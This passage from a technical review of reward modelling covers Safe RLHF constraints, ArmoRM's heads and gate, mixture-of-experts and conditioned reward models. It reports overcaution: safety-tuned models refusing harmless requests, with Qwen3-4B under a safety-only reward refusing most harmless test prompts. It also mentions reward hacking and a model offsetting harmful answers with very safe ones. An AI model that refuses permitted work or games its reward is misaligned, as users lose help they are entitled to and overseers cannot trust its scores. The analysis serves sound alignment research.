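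Limiting the average cost is much weaker than limiting the cost of each response. If the man with the missing car were the only user and the limit were 0, a language model could do best by explaining hot-wiring two times out of three and refusing the third time. The average cost would be 0 and the average reward 3.3, compared with 1.5 for always sending the letter. In practice, a penalty for drifting from the original model softens such extremes, but very safe answers can still offset harmful ones. *Safe RLHF* also offers no formal guarantee that the trained model stays within even the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points this out and proposes a method that provides a guarantee with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which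 constrains the distribution of costs.

### What the experiments found

Safe RLHF trained the language model Alpaca-7B for three rounds, and from the second round on it added prompts collected by attacking the latest model. The share of harmful responses to the test prompts, as judged by crowdworkers, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo score, a rating calculated from wins and losses as in chess, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness with human judges, and by 245 and 268 with GPT-4 as the judge.

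These are large gains, though the starting model had a lot of room to improve. The test prompts came from the harm categories, open datasets and the researchers' own attacks, so they would be a poor check on whether the model had begun to refuse ordinary questions. The cost model also made errors. Its final version, trained on data from all three rounds, put 85.8% of responses on the correct side of zero.

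For comparison, the researchers trained models on a fixed weighted sum, R − νC, with ν at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but the results were still worse than those of the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4 evaluations.

This ablation is often the main evidence for using a limit instead of a weighted sum, but it is less decisive than it looks. The multiplier λ is itself a weight at each step, so once it settles, a run that used its final value from the beginning should, in theory, end in about the same place. The fixed-weight runs may have lost because the seven values were far apart, or because a changing weight helps early in training. The result does support a practical advantage, since one run with a multiplier beat seven runs with guessed weights.

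In another experiment, annotators compared the first-round responses again but gave one overall preference. They agreed on 61.65% of pairs, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. When the researchers checked a tenth of the work, they approved less than 80% of it, down from at least 90% for the separate labels. Ordinary RLHF on the overall labels notably improved helpfulness but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Asking workers two easier questions seems to give cleaner answers than asking them to weigh a crime plan against a refusal, which is a good argument for separate labels whatever the developer later does with them.

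### What double labels make possible

PKU-SafeRLHF compares each pair of responses on both helpfulness and safety, so a developer can count the pairs on which the two criteria favour different responses, which HH-RLHF doesn't allow. A reward model and a cost model trained on these pairs share the same prompts, so a difference in training prompts can't explain why they disagree about a response. Llama 2's two models learned from different mixtures of prompts as well as different criteria.

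Double labels also let a developer postpone deciding how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Software can combine the two comparisons and the safe-or-unsafe labels into a single label under any policy, such as "prefer the safe response if only one is safe, and otherwise the more helpful one". If the policy changes, the software can rebuild the labels without anyone rereading the responses. A worker's overall preference can't be split into separate labels, because the worker never recorded how the responses compared on each criterion. Ji and colleagues also collected overall preferences alongside the double labels, and these can show how often annotators sacrificed helpfulness for harmlessness when the two conflicted.

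Ji and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by training three versions of Alpaca on each. The table shows how often each trained model beat the version it started from.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, one label | Helpfulness, two labels | Harmlessness, one label | Harmlessness, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
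| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

The models trained with two labels won every comparison, but they used Safe RLHF while the single-label models used ordinary RLHF, so some of the gain may come from the training method. Ji and colleagues also had annotators grade the safety of individual responses, and the cost model's zero fell between grades 3 and 4, which was their boundary between unsafe and safe. This agreement suggests that the sign terms work as intended, at least on prompts about harm, which make up most of the dataset.

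### Objections

Training separate helpfulness and safety models takes more memory and computation than training one model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF requires training three models, including the language model itself, and proposes a variant of direct preference optimisation to reduce the memory and computation. Another option is to make the safety model small. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a helpfulness model with 70 billion parameters and a safety model with 8 billion, so the second model adds only about a ninth to the parameter count.

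Someone also has to set the threshold, and data can't fully determine where it belongs. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of safety classifiers from the Qwen team at Alibaba, shows how much the answer depends on whose labels are used as the standard. The classifiers have a middle category, "controversial". The table gives F1 scores, which penalise both missed harms and false alarms, for the 4-billion-parameter version on two public sets of labelled prompts.

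| Treatment of controversial prompts | Aegis | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90.9 | 66.2 |
| Safe | 75.3 | 80.9 |

Aegis's labellers were strict and ToxicChat's were lenient, so no single threshold between safe and unsafe suits both datasets. A developer who pools safety datasets to train a cost model can therefore face conflicting labels even within the one criterion of safety. Defenders of separate models can answer that a pooled score also contains a threshold, but one that nobody chose, whereas a written threshold is open to public criticism. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, but a person still chooses the limit.

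Over-refusal is the most serious practical objection, because refusing is the easiest way to score well on a safety model. Meta increased the safety data used in tuning from none to about 100,000 examples while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples. The average helpfulness score stayed level, and wrongful refusals on ordinary prompts remained rare, at about 0.05%. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts chosen because they sounded dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. When asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the model tuned without safety data supplied some, while the model tuned with all of it declined and suggested being witty instead.

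The Qwen team measured the problem in its extreme form. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with a reward of 1 when the classifier found both the reasoning and the answer safe and 0 otherwise. It then tried a hybrid reward that used the score of a separate helpfulness model but capped it at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and two other models judged safety. These are the results with the model's reasoning mode turned off:

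| Training | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety reward only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

If the refusal rate covers the whole test set, the model with the safety reward must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts. Adding a helpfulness model and a penalty for refusing fixed this, and the model became safer and less inclined to refuse than it was before training. But with reasoning turned on, its accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, dropped from 55.9% to 51.2%. The two judges also differ by almost 12 points on how safe the hybrid model is, another sign that safety ratings depend on the judge. The cap applies to every refusal, including a refusal to help someone poison another person, so the training favours a harmless answer over a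 plain refusal.

The developer still has to combine the two scores into one reward, but can choose the rule openly, and its form matters a good deal. Meta's rule switches between the scores, the multiplier method adds them, and OpenAI's method multiplies them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's method, which the company used for GPT-5. One model scores a response's safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product. A response with a severe violation scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is.

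Multiplying the two scores keeps the reward low for severely unsafe responses, however helpful they are, but lets helpfulness make up for milder safety problems. A borderline response with 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness earns 0.45, while a perfectly safe one with 0.4 for helpfulness earns 0.40. The helpfulness score also gives credit for good alternatives and well-explained refusals. This reduces the incentive for curt refusals, but it makes the two criteria less independent than they were for the annotators of *Safe RLHF*.

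Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training on a similar model. Three to five people judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new model's share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower. The comparison is good evidence for judging the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. It doesn't show whether two reward models work better than one, because the new model also learned from different example answers and neither side used a pooled score.

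### The design in 2025 and 2026

Several developers kept helpfulness and safety criteria separate in 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes one reward model trained on responses ranked for helpfulness and another on responses ranked for harmlessness. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) sends harmful prompts to a moderation tool that scores harm, and harmless or ambiguous ones to a general reward model. This division gave a better balance between safety and refusals than using one preference model for all prompts.

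Sending each prompt to one model takes little compute, but it loses part of the benefit of separate models. Only one criterion applies to each response, so the result for the man with the noisy rooster or the missing car depends on how his prompt was classified. In a pooled model, the same choice is implicit. The Qwen team's hybrid reward and OpenAI's product reward avoid this by scoring every safety-related response on both criteria.

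Accuracy is a weaker reason to train separate helpfulness and safety models than it was when Llama 2 came out. After heavy filtering of its labels, the best pooled model from Liu and colleagues was about equally accurate on helpfulness and harmlessness. Control is a stronger reason, because a developer with only one score per response can't cap the scores of harmful responses without also capping those of merely unhelpful ones.

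Research in 2026 has mostly changed where and how developers apply the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model writes, so a developer could change the balance without retraining. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes its helpfulness and harm scores from the reward and cost models that the *Safe RLHF* researchers released in 2023. Its language model experiment uses Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, so it is weak evidence about how a new constraint method would behave in a large model.

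## The case for one shared network with a head for each criterion

A developer can get separate scores from one language model by adding a small output layer, called a head, for each criterion, instead of training a separate model for each. The model reads the prompt and response, and each head turns the model's internal representation into a score. Most of the computation happens only once, however many heads there are, and the developer still has a separate safety score to cap or weight.

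### How the heads share a network

Let h be the shared network's representation at the end of the response, a list of several thousand numbers. Head k is a list of weights w_k of the same length, and its score is the sum of the products of matching entries:

s_k = w_k · h.

A response usually has labels for only some criteria, so the loss skips the other heads. When the labels are ratings, the loss on one response is

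loss = Σ_k m_k (s_k − y_k)²,

where y_k is the rating on criterion k, and m_k is 1 if the response has that rating and 0 if it doesn't. When the labels are choices between two responses, each head has its own Bradley-Terry loss with the same mask. Filling the gaps with zeros would be a mistake. If 0 stands for "unsafe", the safety head would learn that every response without a safety rating is dangerous.

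In an earlier example, a pooled model gave the disputed pair a compromise score gap of 0.20. With separate heads, a helpfulness head can instead fit a gap of 2.20 on that pair while a harmlessness head fits −1.39, because the heads weight the same representation differently. The developer still has to resolve the disagreement when combining the two scores into one reward.

### A head for each dataset or for each criterion

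A separate head for each dataset can be trained on any collection of preference pairs, but it also learns that dataset's labelling conventions. An HH-RLHF head would learn the tastes of the small group of workers who produced most of the labels, and an SHP head would learn Reddit users' preference for informal language. On a new prompt, the developer would have to choose between the preferences of Reddit users and those of Anthropic's workers, instead of judging how helpful or harmful the response is.

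Training a head for each criterion requires a separate label for each quality, but most open preference datasets record only one verdict per pair. Merging sources under one head also assumes that GPT-4 and paid annotators apply the same standard of "helpfulness". If they don't, the head still trains on conflicting labels. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which concerns language models that ask research questions, avoids this problem by training one head per criterion on labels from a single annotation study.

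*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) tries to do without attribute labels. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to obtain many heads from about 550,000 pooled pairs that record only a winner. The directions have no names, so someone still has to work out what each head measures.

### ArmoRM's nineteen heads

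The best-known model of this kind is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It has 19 heads, trained on ratings from eight datasets.

| Dataset | Rated responses | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
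| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | One judge score |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following head |

The rating scales differ, so Wang and colleagues linearly rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1. A 3 on HelpSteer's scale from 0 to 4 becomes 0.75, and a 7 on UltraFeedback's scale from 1 to 10 becomes 0.67. BeaverTails has only true-or-false safety labels, which become 1 and 0. This aligns the ends of the scales but can't correct for one judge being stricter than another.

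ArmoRM has a separate head for each criterion within each dataset, partly because the same criterion can be rated differently in different datasets. About 200 annotators in the United States rated helpfulness in HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated it in UltraFeedback under a different written standard. Separate heads keep these conventions apart but also preserve their quirks. Safety has only one head, trained on about 5% of the rated responses.

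The shared network was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 already trained as an ordinary reward model using the Bradley-Terry model. Wang and colleagues froze it, saved its representations and fitted the heads by linear regression on a CPU. With the network frozen, the masked loss splits into 19 independent regressions, so training one head can neither damage the others nor improve the representation they share.

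### The gate and the verbosity penalty

To rank responses, ArmoRM combines 19 scores into one. Wang and colleagues thought fixed weights were too rigid, since safety should count for a lot on a prompt that could provoke a harmful answer and for little on a maths problem. They added a gate, a small network that takes only the prompt's representation as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1.

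The gate was trained after the heads, on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, with everything else frozen. The loss was Bradley-Terry, applied to β times the gap between the two responses' combined scores, where β is a scaling factor that starts at 100 and changes during training. The scaling matters because heads trained on ratings between 0 and 1 produce small gaps. A gap of 0.02 would imply a 50.5% preference without scaling and an 88% preference with β at 100.

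Suppose one man writes that he has locked his keys in his car, and another asks how to open his ex-wife's car without her noticing. Response A explains how to slide a wire past the door seal, and response B suggests calling a locksmith. The example uses only two heads and assumes they score the responses the same way for both men, so that any difference in the result comes from the gate.

| | Response A | Response B |
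|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness head | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Safety head | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Locked-out owner: weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Ex-husband: weights 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The owner gets the wire and the ex-husband gets the locksmith. The ranking changes when the weight on helpfulness falls below about 0.63.

Most of the heads also gave higher scores to longer answers, and a gate without negative weights can't subtract that bias. Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted each score before weighting it:

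adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score.

ArmoRM subtracts λ times the verbosity score from each head's score, with λ chosen for each head so that the adjusted scores have no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, λ equals the correlation times the head's standard deviation divided by verbosity's. If a head's scores had a correlation of 0.6 with verbosity, and the standard deviations were 0.20 for the head and 0.15 for verbosity, λ would be 0.8. ArmoRM uses rank correlation, so λ has to be found by numerical search. Each head's λ is the same for every prompt, so the penalty also lowers scores where length is useful, as in a request for a detailed travel plan.

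### Did the heads help?

On RewardBench, ArmoRM beat the reward model that supplied its shared network by more than five points.

| RewardBench category | Starting model, one score | ArmoRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | −2.5 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 | +11.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | +10.9 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 | −0.6 |
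| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 | +5.4 |

A 340-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model scored 89.3. But the comparison doesn't show which part of ArmoRM improved the results. Wang and colleagues did not test it without the gate or without the verbosity penalty, and they added a lot of data, including 80,000 pairs that compare steps in mathematical reasoning. The gain on safety, where criteria conflict most, is much smaller than the gains on hard chat and reasoning.

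In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) reused ArmoRM's attributes, gate data and penalty, but had each head predict 19 quantiles of the rating instead of one value. The model scored 91.2 on the four main categories, against 90.8 for ArmoRM. Dorka also notes that fixed weights could replace the gate.

ArmoRM does less well on newer benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* compares it with its starting model and with a new model trained on the same 19 attributes and the same frozen network. The new model replaces the linear heads with a small network that generates sets of 19 scores and averages them, with no gate.

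| Benchmark | Starting model, one score | ArmoRM | New model, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 63.1 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Correctness | 61.1 | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| RMB | 70.2 | 64.6 | 78.0 |
| RM-Bench | 71.7 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| JudgeBench | 56.6 | 53.2 | 58.6 |
| Average | 64.3 | 62.3 | 66.2 |

ArmoRM scores lower than its own starting model on four of the six measures. Language models trained by reinforcement learning against each reward model ranked in the same order on MT-Bench, a test of conversation: 71.5 with ArmoRM, 73.6 with the starting model and 74.8 with the new one. The gains on the original RewardBench therefore look partly specific to that benchmark.

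The researchers attribute the new model's lead over ArmoRM to its different kind of head, but the new model also dropped the gate, so the comparison can't establish that the head caused the lead. The comparison does show that a learned gate isn't necessary for good results with these ratings.

Pooling ratings through a mask also seems to work. A version trained on 284,000 samples across all 19 attributes scored 63.9 on RewardBench 2, compared with 54.6 for a version trained on 240,000 UltraFeedback samples with five attributes. Much of that gap probably comes from coverage, since RewardBench 2 tests safety and UltraFeedback has no safety ratings. The new model also takes the mask as an input, and the mask reveals the source because nearly every dataset rates its own set of attributes. When using the model, the researchers mark all 19 attributes as present, which never happens in training.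 Accuracy was 65.6 with this setting and 65.1 with the training masks, a difference too small to matter.

### Where the conflict goes

ArmoRM scores each criterion with a separate head, but its gate learns how to weigh the criteria from pooled preference pairs. Critics can therefore object that the same mixture of data still determines the trade-off, just at a later stage.

The car example can test this objection. Suppose a third man asks how to open a locked car without mentioning whose it is, and the gate's training data contain similar prompts from both kinds of dataset. As before, helpfulness labellers prefer response A 90% of the time and harmlessness labellers 20%. If β is 10 and three quarters of the labels come from helpfulness labellers, the gate fits the labels best by giving the helpfulness head a weight of 0.73, and A ranks first. If only a quarter come from helpfulness labellers,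 the best weight is 0.58, and B ranks first. Neither head has changed, so dataset size still decides the ranking.

The objection is therefore correct for prompts that don't reveal their source. For prompts that do, the gate can learn suitable weights, but so can a large pooled model. The mixture is also heavily unbalanced, since UltraFeedback supplies about a third of the gate's pairs, while HH-RLHF's red-teaming pairs and PKU-SafeRLHF together supply at most about 7%.

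A gate also can't represent a limit, because for any one prompt it computes a weighted sum. It would therefore never choose the stern letter in the example of the borrowed car.

ArmoRM's results on RMB fit these criticisms. It picked the best of several responses 63.6% of the time for helpfulness and 49.7% for harmlessness. The new model with the plain average scored 66.2% and 61.4%, even though an equal average gives the only safety head a weight of about 5%. The different kind of head may explain some of the improvement. A cleaner test would keep ArmoRM's heads, retrain the gate with more harm labels and check whether the rankings of responses to ambiguous prompts change.

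Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, looked for conflict inside ArmoRM by listing, for each of four qualities, the ten parts of the network that contributed most to the score. The lists for different qualities overlapped by 43% to 67% in ArmoRM, compared with 82% to 100% in a model with a single score, which suggests that the heads draw on different parts of the network. No two of the four qualities pointed in opposite directions in either model. This is weak evidence that the conflict is gone, because the test pairs came from RewardBench, where one response is supposed to be clearly better. Nadaf also found that a part's contribution to the score didn't predict the effect of replacing its activity.

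Despite this objection, a developer who distrusts the learned weights can discard them and apply a written rule to the same scores, as with separate models, because the heads are trained before the gate. Pooling may still have influenced the shared network. ArmoRM's starting model came from RLHFlow, a project that builds pooled preference mixtures, and the heads can use only information already in that model's representation.

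### Training the heads and the network together

Attribute ratings are scarce, so heads trained on them can be weak. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that averaging the scores of a Bradley-Terry model and a separate multi-attribute model could do worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone at choosing the best of n responses, because the weaker model became a bottleneck.

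They then put both kinds of head on one network and trained everything together, adding the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs to the regression loss on ratings. The two kinds of head can learn from different prompts and responses. In tests on prompts unlike the training data, the joint model was better than the alternatives at resisting reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores without giving better answers. The Bradley-Terry head did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute heads, so it had already benefited from the ratings through the shared network.

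Zhang and colleagues prove that a high Bradley-Terry score guarantees a certain average attribute score, assuming the two are positively related. That assumption is reasonable for ratings of correctness and coherence, as in the HelpSteer2 data they used. Combining helpfulness pairs with a harmlessness rating could violate it, since models trained on one half of HH-RLHF scored far below chance on the other. The experiments are good evidence for sharing a network between criteria that mostly agree, but they don't cover opposed criteria.

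### Experts without attribute labels

A mixture-of-experts reward model replaces named heads with unnamed ones, called experts, and lets training work out what each expert does. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a version in which a small router reads the prompt and gives each expert a weight. The probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A over B) = Σ_k π_k σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B)),

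where π_k is the weight on expert k and r_k is its score. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) applies the same kind of mixture to direct preference optimisation.

In principle, the experts can separate two groups of labellers. With equal weights, one expert predicting 90% and another predicting 20% average to 55%, matching the pooled labels. But two identical experts predicting 55% fit those labels equally well, so the loss is the same whether or not the experts separate the groups. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* therefore adds three terms to the loss: one to concentrate the weights on a few experts for each prompt, one to use all the experts across a batch and one to make their preferences differ.

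Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, trained 20 experts on a frozen reward model and showed how much these terms matter. They applied the terms to each expert's contribution, its weight times its score gap, rather than to its weight alone. On Reddit data without the extra terms, the experts became almost identical. An expert preferred the same response as the full model on 99.8% of its most characteristic pairs, and removing it changed 0.02% of the verdicts.

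A language model also described each expert from the ten pairs to which it contributed most. One set of experts came from the RLHFlow pool of about 700,000 pairs, which combines HH-RLHF, SHP, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and others, according to *Skywork-Reward* (2024). The descriptions mention boxed answers to maths problems, Python code, step-by-step lists and, for three experts, following format rules. One expert favours detailed explanations over refusals, and none of the 20 descriptions mentions harm.

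The make-up of the pool may explain this. According to *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), PKU-SafeRLHF contributes only 26,874 pairs, less than 4% of the total. Ten pairs per expert is a small sample, and a harm criterion could be spread thinly over several experts. Even so, a developer can't count on a mixture of experts to discover a criterion that few labels represent.

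The clearest evidence that experts help with disagreement comes from robotics. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on people's comparisons of simulated robot movements. With labels from 100 annotators, the average score on six movement tasks rose from 77.4 with one expert to 84.3 with four. With the same number of comparisons from only 10 annotators, the advantage almost vanished. On a door-opening task where Yuan and colleagues thought annotators shared one standard, a single expert succeeded more often (80.8% against 74.7%). Without a term to balance the router's weights, the model came to rely on one expert within 1,000 rounds of training.

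These results don't show that the experts learned different people's preferences. The router's input includes the robot's movements but not who judged them, so if two annotators disagree about the same pair, the model gives one compromise answer. The gain may come from criteria that vary with the situation, or from the extra parameters in four experts.

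## The case for telling the model which criterion applies

A mixture of experts has to work out each labeller's standard from the prompts and responses, because its input doesn't include the standard. Developers who pool open datasets usually know it. Every pair comes from a named source, and many sources publish the instructions their labellers followed. The developer can put this information into the reward model's input as a condition c, which turns the Bradley-Terry probability into

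P(A over B) = σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c)).

Training otherwise stays the same. On the disputed pair from earlier, a conditioned model with one output layer can fit the same two gaps as separate heads, 2.20 for helpfulness and −1.39 for harmlessness. The condition can be a bare tag naming the source, a system prompt for each kind of task, or a written criterion for each example. A longer condition gives the model a better chance of handling a criterion it wasn't trained on, but the condition has to describe the labels correctly.

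### Bare source tags

A source tag is a short marker, such as "source: SHP", added to every pair from one dataset. The tag doesn't have to mean anything, because the model learns from the labels what each tag predicts. Tagging takes almost no work and requires no new labels. Like a separate head for each dataset, a tag lets the model learn the dataset's whole labelling convention, including tastes that no instruction mentions.

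Like a separate head, a tag does not help the model judge by a standard that none of the datasets applied. It may also have little effect where the prompt already reveals its source, as in the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF. For that reason, a controlled test described later pairs each half's tag with prompts from the other half.

People may prefer one image overall although the other matches the request better, and ordinary direct preference optimisation then teaches an image generator to match requests worse. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving each pair a tag such as "win lose", which records how the preferred image did on each quality. The method uses every pair twice, the second time with the images swapped and the tag reversed, so the generator can fit both copies only by using the tag.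 Training only on pairs where each image was better on some quality beat ordinary training on random pairs. But the method needs a verdict on every quality for every pair, and most open text datasets record only one verdict per pair.

### A system prompt for each domain

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that reads a different system prompt for each domain. InternLM2 is an open family of language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners, and a system prompt is a set of instructions that precedes a conversation. The reward model started as a language model that could already follow such instructions, so Cai and colleagues had it follow instructions about judging as well. They argue that separate reward models like Llama 2's raise costs and slow training. Their data contained up to 2.4 million preference pairs covering dialogue,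 articles, poetry, summaries, code, mathematics and formatted output.

They also changed the loss. If P is the probability that the model gives to the labeller's actual choice, the focal ranking loss is

loss = −(1 − 2 × max(0, P − 0.5))^γ × ln P, with γ = 2.

The factor in front shrinks the loss on pairs the model already ranks correctly, so that many easy pairs don't dominate training. At P = 0.9 the factor is 0.04, which cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.004. At P = 0.6 the factor is 0.64, which cuts the loss from 0.51 to 0.33. When the model ranks the wrong response first, the factor is 1.

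This loss skews the model's predictions on contested pairs. If labellers choose response A 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model predicts about 80%. If they choose A 55% of the time, the best prediction is about 63%. The score gap therefore no longer equals the log-odds of the labels, and a nearly even split looks like a mild preference.

Another term keeps every score s between −5 and 5:

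penalty = −(ln(s + 5) + ln(5 − s)), with a weight of 0.02.

The penalty hardly changes near 0 and rises without limit as s approaches either end of its range. The ranking loss fixes only the gaps between scores, so two reward models may end up using different ranges. Cai and colleagues wanted a fixed range so that they wouldn't have to retune reinforcement learning for each new reward model. The bound also limits how much larger scores can get under one system prompt than under another.

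During reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer to a query. Software then puts the system prompt for the query's domain in front of the query and answer, and the reward model scores the whole text. The language model in training, its frozen reference copy and the critic (a model that predicts future reward) don't receive this prompt. The language model can therefore learn to satisfy the coding prompt without any user having to type it.

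Cai and colleagues isolated the gain from conditioning by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the same mixture of data with and without the system prompts.

| Test set | Without system prompts | With system prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness (base) | 73.3% | 75.1% | 1.8 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness (online) | 64.5% | 67.0% | 2.5 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness (base) | 72.5% | 73.2% | 0.7 |
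| OpenAI summaries | 68.3% | 75.4% | 7.1 |
| SHP | 69.2% | 75.8% | 6.5 |
| PRM800K, mathematics | 72.1% | 77.2% | 5.1 |

Conditioning helped on every test, but it helped least on harmlessness, where criteria conflict most. The criterion may already have been clear from the red-teaming prompts, as Siththaranjan and colleagues found. But summary requests are just as easy to recognise, and system prompts added 7 points there, so recognising the source can't be the whole explanation. An explicit cue may also be easier for a 7-billion-parameter model to use than an indirect one. The tests come from familiar preference collections, presumably with the matching system prompts. They are good evidence that conditioning reduces interference between known sources, but they don't show how the harmlessness prompt would affect an ordinary request.

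### Choosing a context and judging within it

A developer can't prepare a system prompt for every purpose a user might have. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the problem into choosing a context, meaning whatever the prompt leaves open about the user's purpose, and judging the responses within it. They write the true score gap on a pair as an average over contexts z,

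Δ = Σ_z p(z) Δ_z,

where p(z) is the probability of each context given the prompt and Δ_z is the gap within it. If a model's estimates are p̂(z) and Δ̂_z, its error has an upper bound:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The first sum comes from judging badly within contexts, and the second from misjudging which context applies. The disputed pair has gaps of 2.20 and −1.39, so if helpfulness and harmlessness are equally likely contexts, the overall gap is 0.41. A model that estimates the gaps as 2.0 and −1.2 but gives helpfulness a probability of 70% predicts an overall gap of 1.04. Its error of 0.63 is within the bound of about 0.20 + 0.64 and comes almost entirely from misjudging the context.

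Pitis and colleagues conclude that if a model judges well once it knows the context, annotation money may be better spent on recording contexts than on collecting more preference judgments. Scoring each context separately also lets the developer decide how to combine the scores.

To test whether models do judge well within a context, Pitis and colleagues needed comparisons in which the context determines the better response. They had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in pairs. The two examples in a pair share a prompt and two responses, but their criteria favour opposite responses. In one pair, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A covers vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s, and response B covers sales and supply chains. A should win if the criterion is nutritional facts and history, and B if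 it is the economic impact on the food industry.

Suppose a conditioned reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5 under the nutrition criterion, which gives A an 82% chance of being preferred. Under the economic criterion, the order should reverse. If the scores swap exactly, A's chance falls to 18%. A model that never sees the criterion ranks A and B the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

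Without any criterion, the models scored between 49% and 52% on 1,000 test examples. The table shows their accuracy with a one-sentence criterion and with a scenario, a short description of the user's situation from which the model has to infer what matters.

| Judge | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B, without instruction training | 67.9% | 63.4% |
| UltraRM, 13B | 87.6% | 77.3% |
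| Mistral reward model, 7B | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Same, after training on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People, on 100 examples | 97.0% | 95.0% |

Guessing is right half the time, so these accuracies overstate how often the models follow the criterion or scenario. A model that follows it on a share f of the examples and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of f + (1 − f)/2. If the models behave this way, UltraRM followed the criterion on about 75% of examples and GPT-4 Turbo on about 80%, but GPT-4 Turbo followed the scenario on only about half.

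CARM, the trained model, learned from about 34,000 examples, some from UltraFeedback and the rest reversals like those in the test, which partly explains its near-perfect scores. But the training also taught it something general about reading instructions. On a different benchmark, which uses system prompts written by other researchers as the context, it scored 78.7%, compared with 67.9% for the model it started from and 64.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

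### Principles and rubrics

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that reads a written principle, a prompt and several responses, reasons in writing, and then scores and ranks the responses. They collected 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, using 150 for training and 50 for a benchmark called RABench. Four language models judged how well each response followed the principle, and an algorithm extracted the ordering they largely agreed on. Two people also checked every ranking in the benchmark. The training set had only about 4,000 examples, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

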